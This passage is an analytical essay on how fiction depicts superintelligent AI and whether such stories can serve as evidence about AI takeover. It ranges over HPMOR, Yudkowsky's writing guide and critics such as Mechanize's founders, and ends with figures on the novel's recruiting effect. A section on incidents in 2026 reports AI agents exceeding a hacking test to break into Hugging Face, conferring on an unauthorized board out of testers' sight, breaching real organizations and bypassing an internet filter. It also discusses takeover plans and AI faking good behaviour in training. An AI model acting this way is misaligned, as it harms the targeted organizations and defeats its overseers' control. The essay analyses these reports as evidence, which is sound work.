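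It is harder to show how much smarter than the audience a character is. In the short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, Mr. Humman considers himself one of the best chess players in his small town, though most people there would name Mr. Neumann as the champion. Humman reasons that Neumann is an all-rounder, and therefore a master of nothing, and puts them both in the top tier. Readers may well put unequal fictional minds in one tier too, since past a certain point they can't tell from a character's reasoning whether the character is slightly or vastly smarter than they are.

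### What an author can get cheaply

Yudkowsky gave his advice in the *Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters*, a series of Tumblr posts. In *Yudkowsky's Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters*, katydee (2014) recommended the recently finished series to LessWrong. A commenter there reported that Wildbow, when shown the guide, replied that he just did what felt natural.

The guide accepts Vinge's Law but lists three ways to cheat a little, as Arbital summarizes it:

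- The author can go back and plant whatever the character will need in earlier chapters, while the character has to manage with what is at hand.
- The author can choose only problems that the character is able to solve, while the character seems to be dealing with whatever comes along.
- The author can decide that an idea which sounds excellent will also work. In real life many such ideas fail.

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* has a good example of planting. Wizards in the novel believe that Transfiguration, the magic of turning one thing into another, works only on whole objects. Harry reasons that physics has no category for "an eraser", because people draw the line around those particles in their minds. With much effort, he transfigures part of an eraser. Much later he kills a troll the same way, by turning a thin slice of its brain into acid. By then the technique seems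 like a normal part of his abilities, so it is reasonable to expect readers to remember it when he is in worse trouble.

The eraser also illustrates the guide's standard for an intelligent character. Yudkowsky blames Hollywood's false geniuses on lazy writers who want to depict genius without doing any thinking themselves. If Anyone Builds It lists some of the usual substitutes, including a British accent, a large vocabulary, a memory full of science facts, and no success in romance. These tell the audience that a character is clever but give them nothing to use. Readers can use Harry's reasoning about the eraser to ask whether some other boundary exists in the world or only in people's heads.

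The third cheat is easy to overuse. One hostile critic of the novel complained that Harry mostly looks at a problem, thinks hard and knows the answer, which is a poor lesson in science. For the same reason, a fictional AI's inventions usually work on the first try.

An author can also use extra time to make a character smarter. Arbital cites the novelist Larry Niven's observation that a character can take seconds to solve a puzzle that took the author months. The humans in "That Alien Message" are an extreme case, with about 1,900 years to think for every second that passes for their captors. But Niven still found superhuman intelligence very hard to write, because speed gives a character more thoughts but not better ones. In Wales's story, Luthor outwits Superman even though Superman has this kind of speed.

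In *HPMOR*, a 2025 interview about the novel, Gretta asked Yudkowsky how to give a clever hero difficulties. He advised writers to strengthen the opposition before adding weaknesses to the hero. He gave Draco Malfoy good training, had Hermione beat Harry in every class except broomstick riding, and made the Defense Professor an older, wiser and more evil version of Harry, where another author might have made Harry hopeless with people. He also suggested basing a character's mistakes on the author's own, particularly those that seemed sensible at the time. This is useful for writing characters who build a dangerous AI, such as Hanna, who accepts Hasbro's money for reasons that would have persuaded many readers.

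### Leaving the reasoning out

A writer can describe a chess champion's win without giving the moves, by showing the opponent turn pale and resign. In "Failed Utopia #4-2", Yudkowsky similarly avoids having to write a debate in which the AI brilliantly answers Stephen's arguments. The AI has finished its work by the time Stephen wakes, and it claims to know all his arguments already.

The disadvantage is that readers can't check reasoning they never see. They have to take the AI's word that men and women would be happier apart, and some readers resented that. Asimov avoided this in "The Evitable Conflict" by having Susan Calvin work backwards from small economic errors to the Machines' plan. Readers can follow her human reasoning and judge the Machines by how well the results fit together.

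Another method is to tell the story through a less intelligent character, as the Sherlock Holmes stories do with Dr. Watson. When the old world ends in *Worth the Candle*, a farmer meets his avatar and tests it by asking for gold. Wales only has to imagine what a suspicious farmer would ask and what would convince him, not the intelligence behind the avatar, which is holding separate conversations with everybody else at the same time.

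The observer has to be surprised now and then, or readers won't notice that the other mind is cleverer. One reviewer made this complaint about *Red Heart*, where Yunna hardly ever surprises her trainers. Harms did without an observer in *Crystal Society*, where Face narrates her own schemes and so can seem only as clever as the schemes he could devise.

### Harry's final exam

At the end of chapter 113 of *Methods of Rationality*, Harry stands naked in a graveyard, holding only his wand and facing Voldemort and 36 of his followers. Yudkowsky stopped there in early 2015 and gave his readers 60 hours to save Harry. If nobody found a workable solution, he would post a shorter and sadder ending.

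He set strict conditions. Nobody was coming to help Harry, no argument could make Voldemort good, and Harry could use only abilities he had already shown. The Death Eaters would fire if Harry raised his wand or spoke in anything except Parseltongue, the language of snakes, in which nobody can lie.

Yudkowsky cited Vinge's Principle in the instructions. He wrote that asking what a perfect player would do should produce no better answer than asking what you would do yourself. Harry could therefore do anything that a reader could explain exactly, but a reader could not just say that Harry talks his way out. Each reader had 3,600 times as long to think as Harry, who had about a minute.

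Readers' catalogue of the replies has 1,843 entries. About a quarter of the first 88 offered no solution, and several of their writers conceded defeat. Other readers had Harry dig a tunnel by magic, summon a phoenix or turn Voldemort's blood into poison. On LessWrong, one reader pointed out that Harry didn't need to make a gun if he could make a bullet that was already moving. Another had him argue that the prophecy about tearing apart the stars might mean mining them for energy to save the world, in which case killing him could be the real disaster. A third jokingly suggested that he use a mathematical theorem to divide himself into two identical Harrys, one of whom would escape. The theorem proves that such a division exists but gives no way to carry it out, so the idea fails Yudkowsky's test.

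At least six of the first 88 entries involved a fine thread through the air, which is close to what Harry does in the next chapter. While keeping Voldemort talking, Harry transfigures a speck of his own wand into spider silk and extends it around the Death Eaters' necks. He then turns the silk into carbon nanotubes and pulls the loops tight, beheading the Death Eaters and cutting off Voldemort's hands. He knocks Voldemort out with a stunning spell that swerves to follow its target.

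Yudkowsky gives enough detail for readers to check part of this. Harry can transfigure a cubic millimeter, enough for ten centimeters of thread, in a fraction of a second. If each Death Eater needs three meters and each cubic millimeter takes a tenth of a second, the 36 loops take 108 seconds, which fits within the conversation. But one reader doubted that anybody could perfectly loop thread over so many heads at a distance, in the open air, on the first attempt. Another thought an earlier chapter should have made it clearer that Transfiguration needs no words.

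More readers objected that Voldemort had left Harry his wand. Voldemort takes Harry's clothes as a precaution, so it is hard to see why he would overlook it. Yudkowsky considered rewriting the chapter so that most of the Death Eaters watched for a rescue and one of them had paralyzed Harry. Several readers preferred a simpler change, in which Voldemort lets Harry keep the wand in case Harry has to demonstrate a secret. One reader wasn't satisfied with "overconfidence" as an explanation, because it would not have led anybody to predict the mistake. By the chess standard, Voldemort is not efficient relative to the audience, since thousands of people could see his blunder.

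Manapop's reviewer thought that the readers had become "something of a Super AI" by combining their solutions. Yudkowsky had recommended working alone, but one reader replied that two mathematicians together are cleverer than the better one alone. A crowd can find ideas that an author would miss, and recognizing a good plan is usually easier than inventing one, so a crowd is perhaps the most honest way around Vinge's Law. The result still depends on the author's judgment of which ideas would work. Harry's solution was not obviously beyond a single clever person, and the readers probably did more to expose Voldemort's stupidity than to make Harry superhuman.

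### How many pieces the machine starts with

A fictional AI wins because the author decides that it does. Iceman chooses the people CelestAI persuades and decides that her inventions work. A skeptic can reasonably say that readers can learn nothing from such victories about the limits on a real machine, which might have to wait months for an experiment, lack some crucial fact, or deal with people who tell each other what it has said to them.

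The best reply is that a mind smarter than the writer could think of any winning plan the writer can, and might find a better one. The writer's lack of imagination therefore makes the fictional machine too weak. GPT-4o's advice to Ultron is a small example, since even a 2024 language model could improve on the screenwriters' plan.

This reply works only if the plan would succeed outside the story, and the guide's third cheat lets an author assume that it would. Thinking of an engineered virus is much easier than making one that does what you want. GPT-4o's list therefore supports the modest claim that a superintelligence wouldn't rely on robots that people can fight hand to hand, but it doesn't show that any of the better plans would work.

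Chess provides evidence from outside fiction, since programs beat every human player. Magnus Carlsen could also beat most people without one of his rooks. But skill can't make up for every missing piece, since nobody can checkmate an opponent with only a king. Chess also has fixed rules and no hidden information, and a program can practice millions of games against itself before it plays a human. Disagreements about AI takeover are partly about what resources the AI would start with and how much it could practice. Fiction can't settle them, because the author chooses the AI's starting conditions.

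### A mind that speaks good English

Most of these machines talk like articulate people. Dialogue lets an author explain a strange goal quickly and gives the human characters something to answer. But every line also raises Campbell's problem again, because a fictional superintelligence can argue only as well as its author. If a reader thinks of a better reply than the human character does, the machine seems to win by luck or because its opponents are stupid.

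Dialogue also makes the machine seem human in pace, because the speakers take turns and appear to think at roughly the same speed and pay each other the same attention. A mind that runs a million times faster than ours would experience a two-second pause as about 23 days. *Her* is unusual in addressing this mismatch openly, when Samantha admits to Theodore how many other people she is talking to.

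Fluent speech also makes a mind seem familiar. If a machine says it is sorry, readers tend to assume it has the feeling that would make a person say so. Yudkowsky's Babyeaters are harder to misread this way because their greeting is translated clumsily, which shows how badly human words fit their values. But a machine that spoke only in clumsy translations would be tiring to read for a whole novel, and it would be a less accurate picture of current AI, which writes fluently whatever is going on inside it.

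A scene built on dialogue can also make the conversation seem to decide the outcome. Harry's exchange with Voldemort in the graveyard is tense and quite clever, and Voldemort wins most of it, rejecting one bargain after another and at one point accusing Harry of stalling. But Harry is only half paying attention, because the thread is already around the Death Eaters' necks.

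## Whether a story can be an argument

Harry's thread and CelestAI's inventions work because their authors decided that they would. Yudkowsky had warned years earlier against relying on *fictional evidence*, meaning invented events that people treat as observations about the real world. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complained that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. LessWrong traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003.

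People who mention *The Matrix* rarely claim that it is true, so Yudkowsky had to explain how mentioning it does harm. One problem is that storytellers choose events to entertain. He quotes Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct and nothing replaces it. Such an extinction may be more likely than a heroic victory over robot soldiers, but it would be dull to watch.

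Correcting for this bias isn't enough, because an author can't give probabilities for what happens next or write "I don't know", as a forecaster can. The author has to choose one version, including details like the color of a character's earrings. Yudkowsky parodied a story told in probabilities, in which Bob Merkelthud creeps through an alien spacecraft with a titanium sword (30 percent), a crowbar (20 percent) or a black disc from Stonehenge (45 percent), and there is a fair chance that Susan Wifflefoofer is there instead of him.

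A familiar story also shapes which questions people ask. People who start from *The Matrix* think of robot armies and ask who will win, and may never ask how many kinds of mind an engineer could build. Journalists asked Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.* He compared this to asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich.

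Yudkowsky's last complaint was that people remember fiction as they remember history. They ask "didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" as they might ask about a war on another planet. They don't take the films for prophecy, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on August 29, 1997, the date of Skynet's attack. Yudkowsky once made the same mistake himself. Someone cited a Vernor Vinge character as evidence that brain implants wouldn't make people much cleverer, and Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the man had lost most of his hardware. He then realized that the man didn't exist and that the only real fact was Vinge's choice to write him that way.

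The psychological evidence in Yudkowsky's essay has held up less well than the rest of it. He relied partly on experiments in which briefly seeing a single word shifted people's judgments, and other researchers have since failed to reproduce many of the more dramatic results of this kind. Measuring how much a story changes its readers' beliefs requires separate experiments.

### A hundred bits and ten details

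Yudkowsky described the idea that AI will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, as a 100-bit claim. The number is only illustrative. Suppose there are 2<sup>100</sup> equally likely futures, about 10<sup>30</sup>, and this is one of them. Each bit of evidence for a claim doubles the odds in its favor. After 98 bits, the odds are 1 to 4, so the claim has a 20 percent chance of being true. After 103 bits, the odds are 8 to 1 in favor, and after 108 they are 256 to 1.

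Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to pick the claim out from its rivals, and only a little to confirm it. Picking one book out of a library of a million takes about 20 bits. A friend who points to a random shelf and asks whether your book is the third from the left has skipped almost all of that work. Someone who asks "*The Matrix*, yes or no?" has skipped the 98 bits in the same way, and thinking carefully about the film's capsules can't make up for having no reason to consider them.

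Each uncertain detail makes a story as a whole less likely. If a story about the future contains ten independent details, each 80 percent likely, the chance that all ten are true is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11 percent. With twenty such details, it is about 1 percent. A reader may still think the whole story is likely because each detail seems believable on its own.

In practice, a story's details are seldom independent. If ten details were each 80 percent likely, and one cause made them all true or false together, the whole story would be 80 percent likely. A story can also get most of its details wrong and still be right about the main point. Skynet's attack didn't happen in 1997, but that is very weak evidence about whether it is wise to give a computer control of nuclear weapons.

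### Whether the community follows its own rule

Within two years of the essay, Yudkowsky published "That Alien Message", "Failed Utopia #4-2" and "Three Worlds Collide". Writing them was consistent with his rule, because the mistake is drawing conclusions from fiction. Someone who says "Hanna tried a consent rule, and look what happened" is making the same mistake as the people who bring up *The Terminator*.

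The point about framing is harder to answer, because it applies even when nobody treats the story as evidence. Readers who learned about AI from these stories tend to assume one machine, one definite goal and one chance to get it right, and they can't correct for those assumptions unless they notice them. Iceman came to think in 2023 that the picture he had used was misleading.

Yudkowsky and Soares address the problem in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of the book's three parts tells the story of Sable, an AI that escapes from a fictional company called Galvanic and eventually wipes out humanity. In *Resources for Part II*, a page of the book's online supplement, they say that the story "isn't a prediction". They accept that any particular path becomes unlikely after a few choices, even if each choice is plausible, but argue that the outcome can be easier to predict than the path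 because many paths lead to the same outcome.

Suppose a takeover plan has six steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success. The plan would succeed about 26 percent of the time. But if an AI could try ten such plans, all independent, at least one would succeed about 95 percent of the time. So if many independent plans are available, one weak step in Sable's plan is not enough reason to dismiss the whole danger.

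Adding more plans doesn't help if they all share an assumption. All ten might require an AI that wants to get rid of people, or at least doesn't care whether they survive. If that is only 30 percent likely, no number of plans can raise the total probability above 30 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to recognize this. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they write that the arguments in the first part of the book make the case and the story only illustrates them.

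They add on the same page that ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing than one, but that depends on who writes them. A hundred stories by people who already expect disaster would mostly show how well such people can imagine it. The same writers invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story, and report that optimistic versions tend to make the AI unrealistically weak or easy to align. But a detailed story with a happy ending would be as unlikely in its particulars as one that ends in disaster, so failing to write a convincing one is poor evidence that things will end badly.

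They also chose a near-future setting because it was easy to write, and admit that this made the story "more plausible, and thus less realistic". Someone in 1925 would have found an accurate account of social media confusing and hard to believe. If they are right, how believable a story feels is a bad guide to its accuracy, which weakens both praise for a story's realism and complaints about its strangeness.

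*More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine Asterisk, argues against treating the details of takeover stories as mere illustration, because slightly different stories suggest different research and policies. For example, close control of computer chips might prevent a single AI like Sable, but it would do much less about the polite automated companies in "A Disneyland Without Children", which take over by buying land. A government can't prepare for "many paths" in general, so at some point it has to decide which details it believes.

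### Beggars, violinists and falling stones

Philosophers have long argued about whether readers can learn anything from literature. Noël Carroll, in *The Wheel of Virtue* (2002), discusses three common reasons for doubt: the truths in novels are banal, novels offer no evidence for them, and novels don't argue for them. He replies that philosophers also make up stories. Judith Jarvis Thomson, for instance, asked readers in 1971 to imagine waking up in a hospital bed connected to a famous violinist, who will die if they disconnect him. Thomson wanted to know whether a right to life includes a right to use somebody else's body, and a case can test that even if it never happened.

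In a postscript to his essay "Truth in Fiction", David Lewis explained how a story can prove that something is possible. He wrote that he found it hard to tell whether there could be such a thing as a dignified beggar. If there could, an author could prove it by writing a story about one, although the story would need more detail than philosophers' examples usually have. Adding details to an imagined future makes it less likely as a prediction, but helps a reader check that it is coherent.

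John Norton, a philosopher of science, holds that thought experiments are simply arguments with picturesque details that the conclusion doesn't need. Galileo used one to refute the theory that heavier stones fall faster. If they did, a light stone and a heavy stone tied together should fall faster than the heavy stone alone, because together they weigh more. But they should also fall more slowly, because the light stone would hold the heavy one back. This contradiction refutes the theory without anyone having to drop a stone, and the color of the stones is irrelevant.

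Norton's view suggests testing AI fiction by removing the incidental details and seeing whether an argument remains. An invented case can refute the claim that a rule will *always* protect people, but adding more cases can't show how often the rule would fail, because authors can make up as many failures as they like. Even a claim about what is possible needs care, because a story about a perpetual motion machine can seem coherent to a reader who doesn't know enough physics.

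The argument about consent in *Friendship is Optimal* passes the test because it holds even without the ponies or an AI. A consent rule like Hanna's gives little protection against someone who can keep asking until they get a yes. For much the same reason, many countries give people who buy from a doorstep salesman a few days to change their minds. But the novella gives no reason to think that real developers would choose such a weak rule.

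"That Alien Message" makes two arguments, and only the first holds up. The first, that a little data can rule out a great many theories, rests on arithmetic, and Yudkowsky could have made it without any aliens. The second, that a mind with only a screen to speak through could escape, depends on outsiders who cooperate and chemistry that works. Nothing in the escape is contradictory, so the story is a fair answer to someone who thinks such a mind could *never* affect the world outside, but not to someone who thinks the attempt would probably fail.

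Readers lose something when they reduce a story to its argument. Hilary Putnam wrote in the 1970s that he learned from Céline's novel *Journey to the End of the Night* how the world looks to someone who is sure that people are hateful. He counted this as knowledge of a possibility, not knowledge that people are hateful. Readers of *Crystal Society* similarly learn how the world looks to Face, a mind that wants only admiration. An engineer who has read the novel may be quicker to wonder why a machine is being so charming, even though the novel is no evidence that the machine has a bad reason.

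### Erewhon and the mangle

In *Orga is not Mecha*, the literary scholar Teresa Heffernan (2023) argues that the fear of superintelligence began when scientists took Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) literally. The novel describes a people who worry that machines will evolve and rule them, so they destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. Butler later explained that he had applied Darwin's theory where it didn't belong to make fun of the misuse of analogy.

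Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, cited Butler's novel *Erewhon* in his 1950 paper on machine intelligence. In 1951 he wrote that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. In the 1960s his former colleague Irving John Good, who first described an intelligence explosion, wrote that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. Good then advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, whose computer, HAL, later inspired AI researchers. Heffernan sees a circle in which fiction inspires scientists, who inspire more fiction, without anyone supplying evidence. Climate scientists, by contrast, have spent decades measuring the damage they warn about.

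Heffernan also thinks the fear persists because people in the AI industry can't face their responsibility for environmental and social harm, and unconsciously blame imaginary machines instead. But some people worry about both those harms and AI takeover, and even if she is right about the motive, the fear could still be justified.

The history she tells is more troubling, because Turing does cite a satire where a reader would want an argument. But an idea can come from fiction and still be right. In 1932 Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free*, a novel about atomic bombs, and the following year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Experiments on uranium several years later, not the novel, gave people a reason to believe in atomic bombs, and that evidence would have been just as strong if Szilard had never read Wells.

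Heffernan objects to reading stories literally, not to learning from them. She reads *A.I.*, in which a robot boy hopes that a fairy will make him real, as a fable about companies that sell fantasies while the seas rise. The community's fiction is an awkward case for her, because Iceman wants readers to take Hanna's rule literally, as a rule that somebody might write, and to look for the flaw in it.

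Grba sets nearly the same limit on fiction as Lewis does. He accepts that fictional AI can provide metaphors for thought experiments if readers treat it critically, but not that it can provide valid forecasts. He adds that superintelligence would be unprecedented, so forecasters have no past cases to check their estimates against. He also doubts that anyone can sensibly multiply the value of an outcome by its probability when the probability is so uncertain.

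That is a good objection to Lex Luthor, who gets his two million deaths by multiplying the world's population by a guessed probability. If the true chance were one in a million, his answer would be two thousand deaths. Luthor could fairly reply that not knowing the chance doesn't make it zero, and that ignoring Superman is also a bet. But he ought to present his answer as a wide range, and few people would commit murder based on an estimate of somewhere between two thousand and two million deaths.

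Grba remarks that you can usually replace "superintelligence" with "magic" or "deity" in these speculations without changing what they mean. This is true of "Failed Utopia #4-2", whose AI introduces itself as a genie, and it shows that Yudkowsky simply assumed the AI's power. The story's point about the 107 precautions doesn't depend on that assumption, because a list of forbidden acts has gaps no matter how powerful the agent looking for them is.

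### Cookies and dragons

In November 2025, the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), which attacks Yudkowsky and Soares's use of stories. They point out that nearly every chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is fiction or begins with a parable. The chapter meant to show why AIs will have alien goals includes a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI called Mink but, they say, effectively no research on real systems. They say the method is closer to theology than to science.

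Barnett and colleagues' main complaint is that the theory seems to fit anything an AI does. It can attribute bad behavior to alien drives and good behavior to training that taught the AI to seem nice. They compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everybody. That is possible, and people bake from many motives, but the suspicion is silly without some specific reason for it.

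The essay also objects to a parable in which Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it wouldn't matter whether captive dragons grew up quickly or slowly, because the adults would roast their keepers either way. It replies that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would help in taming them. Yudkowsky's own rule about fictional evidence applies here, because he and Soares chose dragons that never become tame.

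Mechanize's founders prefer evidence from real AI. They say that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because developers released them, noticed problems and fixed them. They expect a long period between harmless AIs and ones that could conquer the world, during which AIs can resist people in some ways but not in others. They compare such AIs to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world.

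In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a reply on LessWrong, S.K. restates the book's case chapter by chapter without the parables. The case is that training rewards certain behavior, an AI's goals will at best correlate with what training rewarded, those goals are hard to predict, and a much more capable AI would win a conflict over them. S.K. calls the love of metaphor an unfortunate habit that makes the arguments look worse than they are. The summary supports this, because the argument is still there without the aliens. But the summary also makes it easier to see the argument's weakest step, from goals that are hard to predict to goals that are deadly, which the stories had obscured.

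S.K. also shows how real cases can strengthen fictional evidence. The Mechanize essay claims that people reliably absorb the morals of the culture that raises them. S.K. answers with Theodore Dreiser's novel *An American Tragedy*, about a man who plots to kill his pregnant girlfriend, then adds that Dreiser based it on a real case and reportedly knew of fifteen similar ones. The fifteen cases are weak evidence, because they don't show how many people raised the same way did nothing similar.

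A commenter on the EA Forum thought it was silly to demand experiments, since some dangers would appear only in very capable systems. If a person can think of a way to fake good behavior during training, a cleverer machine might think of it too. That is a sound reason for concern, but, like Lewis's beggar, it shows only that something is possible. The book's title claims that everyone dies, and a claim that strong needs evidence about how training usually turns out.

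### The incidents of 2026

Some evidence came the next summer, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities between July 11 and 13, 2026. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

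Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In September, an OpenAI agent bypassed a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

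These incidents support instrumental convergence, one of the stories' main assumptions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed it on a small scale. They were trying to do well on a test, and breaking into another company's computers looked useful for that. Grba saw no reason to believe that software with a fixed goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose, but the agents didn't need that purpose to attack. The unauthorized message board and the defeated filter also resemble *Crystal Society*, where the siblings confer out of the scientists' sight and get around the web filter.

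The resemblance has limits. The siblings want different things and trade favors, while the agents were working on the same kind of task. The testers had also asked the agents to hack, so the agents exceeded their permission but did not switch to a different kind of task. In the tests with configuration errors, a model may not have understood that its target was real. None of these reports describes an agent that had a lasting plan for the world, as CelestAI does, or that talked people into giving up control.

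The aftermath of the attack also differed from most of the plots. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and by July 20 OpenAI had traced it to its own agents and begun to contain them. This looks more like the middle period that Mechanize's founders expected, in which AIs cause trouble and people get another chance. But the controls OpenAI tightened after this failure didn't prevent the September incident. Nobody has yet tested the claim that a first mistake with a superintelligence would be permanent, because none of these systems was powerful enough to make a mistake permanent.

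How much the incidents should change anyone's mind depends on how likely each rival theory made them. Suppose you gave the takeover theory a 20 percent chance, and it made incidents like these 90 percent likely by 2026. Your 20 percent should rise to about 27 percent if the alternative made them 60 percent likely, and stay the same if the alternative also made them 90 percent likely. Readers can't get these numbers from the novels. Harms had Socrates defeat a web filter in 2016, but he didn't say in the novel how likely he thought a real AI was to do so.

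## What is known about recruiting and persuading readers

A story can change what someone believes or does for a living even if it is poor evidence about AI. The best-documented case is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. The novel barely mentions AI, but hundreds of its readers ended up in a community that worried about it.

### How many members came through Harry Potter

LessWrong surveyed its users in late 2012, before the novel was finished. *2012 Survey Results* (2012) reports that 262 of the 1,195 respondents, or 22.1 percent, said they had found the site through the novel. Another 265 had been around since the days of Overcoming Bias, and 147 had come through a friend. Women made up 14 percent of those who came through the novel and about 10 percent of users overall, a difference the survey's author considered minor.

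In the survey, 659 respondents had read every chapter of the novel published by then, but only 306 had read nearly all of the Sequences, the essays it was supposed to lead people to. Joining the site also didn't mean accepting Yudkowsky's view of AI. Asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90 percent of humanity before 2100, 13.5 percent of respondents chose unfriendly AI, while 23 percent chose an engineered pandemic and 14.5 percent chose environmental collapse. Those who chose another disaster may still have worried a good deal about AI.

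The novel's share is smaller and harder to measure in effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and funds much AI safety work. In the 2019 survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organization, 2,137 people said where they had first heard of the movement, and 9.6 percent named LessWrong. LessWrong had become a less common route by 2022. Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* reports that 13.1 percent of its more than 3,500 respondents first heard of effective altruism through a book, article or blog post. Among the books, people mentioned *Methods of Rationality* more often than any except Peter Singer's books and William MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*.

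Those surveys have no separate category for the novel, so some of the people it recruited appear under "LessWrong" and others under "book". Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, counted the novel separately in a 2020 survey of people who were doing, or might do, work on the long-term future. A somewhat larger share of them had come through LessWrong or the novel than in that year's general survey of the movement. The novel may matter more among people who work on such problems than among the movement's members overall, though with only 217 cases the difference could be partly chance.

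Even a careful count depends on how a first introduction is defined. Open Philanthropy credited the novel when a friend mentioned it to a respondent who then read it all and spent months on LessWrong. Its analyst reasoned that any friend could have recommended the novel but no other book could have replaced it, and admitted that this way of counting might be inconsistent. Another person played some part in 36 percent of all the first encounters Open Philanthropy recorded.

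### The readers who never fill in a survey

All these figures come from people who joined, so they leave out readers who enjoyed the novel and went back to other fan fiction, and those who gave up after three chapters. The survey figure of 22.1 percent would be the same whether 100,000 or a million people had tried the novel by 2012, but the 262 recruits would be about one reader in 380 in the first case and one in 3,800 in the second.

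The novel may also have put people off. If it brought in 300 people but repelled 200 who would have joined after reading an essay, a survey of the community would count only the 300, even though the net gain was 100. Nobody knows how many people the novel repelled, but the number is unlikely to be zero, since some critics find the whole genre condescending. One respondent to the 2012 survey described LessWrong as a "Robot god apocalypse cult spinoff from Harry Potter."

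Some recruits would have found LessWrong without the novel. A teenager who likes long arguments about probability, for example, might have found it through a blog a year later. Others joined and later left, and Sleegers and Moss warn that this can distort comparisons between people who joined in different years. The surveys show that the novel was one of the main ways people came to LessWrong in its early years, but they can't show how likely it is to change a new reader, which anyone paying to give it away would want to know.

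### Copies for mathematicians

In early 2019 Mikhail Yagudin asked the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports projects meant to improve the distant future, for $28,000. He wanted to give printed copies to contestants at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad. The organizers would hand out the books as prizes to about 650 young people, at a cost of roughly $43 each. The fund's managers recommended the grant, but a private donor provided the money before the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve the fund's payments, made a decision.

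Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, gave his reasons in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019). He wrote that many of the community's best people had joined through the novel, including some of that round's grantees and some of the managers. He also thought it taught scientific thinking unusually well, because readers follow a character's thoughts as he forms a hypothesis and drops it when a prediction fails, and they can work out much of the plot in advance by doing the same. His last reason was that olympiad contestants are very able and young enough that most haven't chosen a university.

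Habryka's point about age has some support, since half the people in Open Philanthropy's survey had encountered these ideas by age 20, and 27 percent by 18. But pointing to the community's best people is a weak argument, because it leaves out everyone who read the novel and did something else. A committee that includes people recruited by a book will also tend to overestimate how often the book recruits. Habryka acknowledged that he didn't know Yagudin or his team, and he called their ability to carry out the plan the weakest link in his argument.

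Critics thought that a claim to be among the best uses of $28,000 needed much better evidence. One asked why anyone hoping to interest mathematicians in effective altruism would choose a novel that hardly mentions it over *Doing Good Better*, which was more relevant and cheaper. The reply was that the novel was meant to improve contestants' thinking, not to recruit them into the movement, and that any contestants it inspired already had summer programs to attend.

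That is a fair answer about the choice of book, since a relevant book can't help a teenager who never opens it, but it doesn't answer the complaint about evidence. The novel is free online, so the money bought only whatever benefit a printed prize has over a link. The 2020 olympiad then took place remotely because of the pandemic, and nobody seems to have published a follow-up of the contestants.

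In a much larger giveaway in Russia, unconnected with that grant, Mikhail Samin raised money from the public and printed 21,000 copies of a Russian translation, each in three volumes. *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian* reports that 11,000 went to people who had backed the campaign and 400 to winners of international and Russian olympiads. About 250 of those winners also asked for *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on keeping AI under control. Those requests are one of the few signs that readers of the novel took an interest in AI itself, although the winners weren't a random group, since they had all asked for free books.

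The organizers eventually had contact details for about 1,500 students and former students but barely followed up with them. They sent one email about a fellowship to some who were still at school, and a couple became fellows. In May 2026 Samin, who still had 5,500 copies to give away, reported in *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR?* that more than half of the people who rated the books gave them 10 out of 10. These ratings measure enjoyment, and people who loved a book are more likely to rate it.

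Two former olympiad medalists disagreed about whether this was worthwhile. One, who had come to AI safety partly through reading the novel ten years earlier, found the plan extremely reasonable. The other saw no value in giving the novel to potential researchers. Samin said that nearly everyone of Russian origin in AI safety had come to the field through the novel. Even if he is right, his claim covers only the few who entered the field, not the thousands of other readers.

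The givers could have learned more by giving the novel to half of the 650 contestants, chosen at random, and a different book to the others, then asking all of them five years later what they were working on. But if 2 percent would have gone into AI safety anyway and the novel doubled that to 4 percent, there would be about 13 such people in one group and 6 or 7 in the other. Chance often produces a gap that size, and a standard statistical test would detect the effect only about a third of the time. A trial would need thousands of contestants, or a result that shows up sooner, such as whether contestants ask for a book about AI.

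### A small readership and a very large one

No other story by the community's writers has comparable figures for recruits, and most seem to have far fewer readers. Habryka believed in 2019 that hundreds of thousands of people had read *Methods of Rationality*, which was then the most reviewed Harry Potter story on FanFiction.net. On Goodreads, *The Metropolitan Man* has about twice as many ratings as *Friendship is Optimal*, with *Crystal Society* in between, but none has many more than a thousand. Most people who read a free story online never rate it on another site, so the true readership is much larger. The counts suggest that the stories most directly about takeover have had thousands or tens of thousands of readers.

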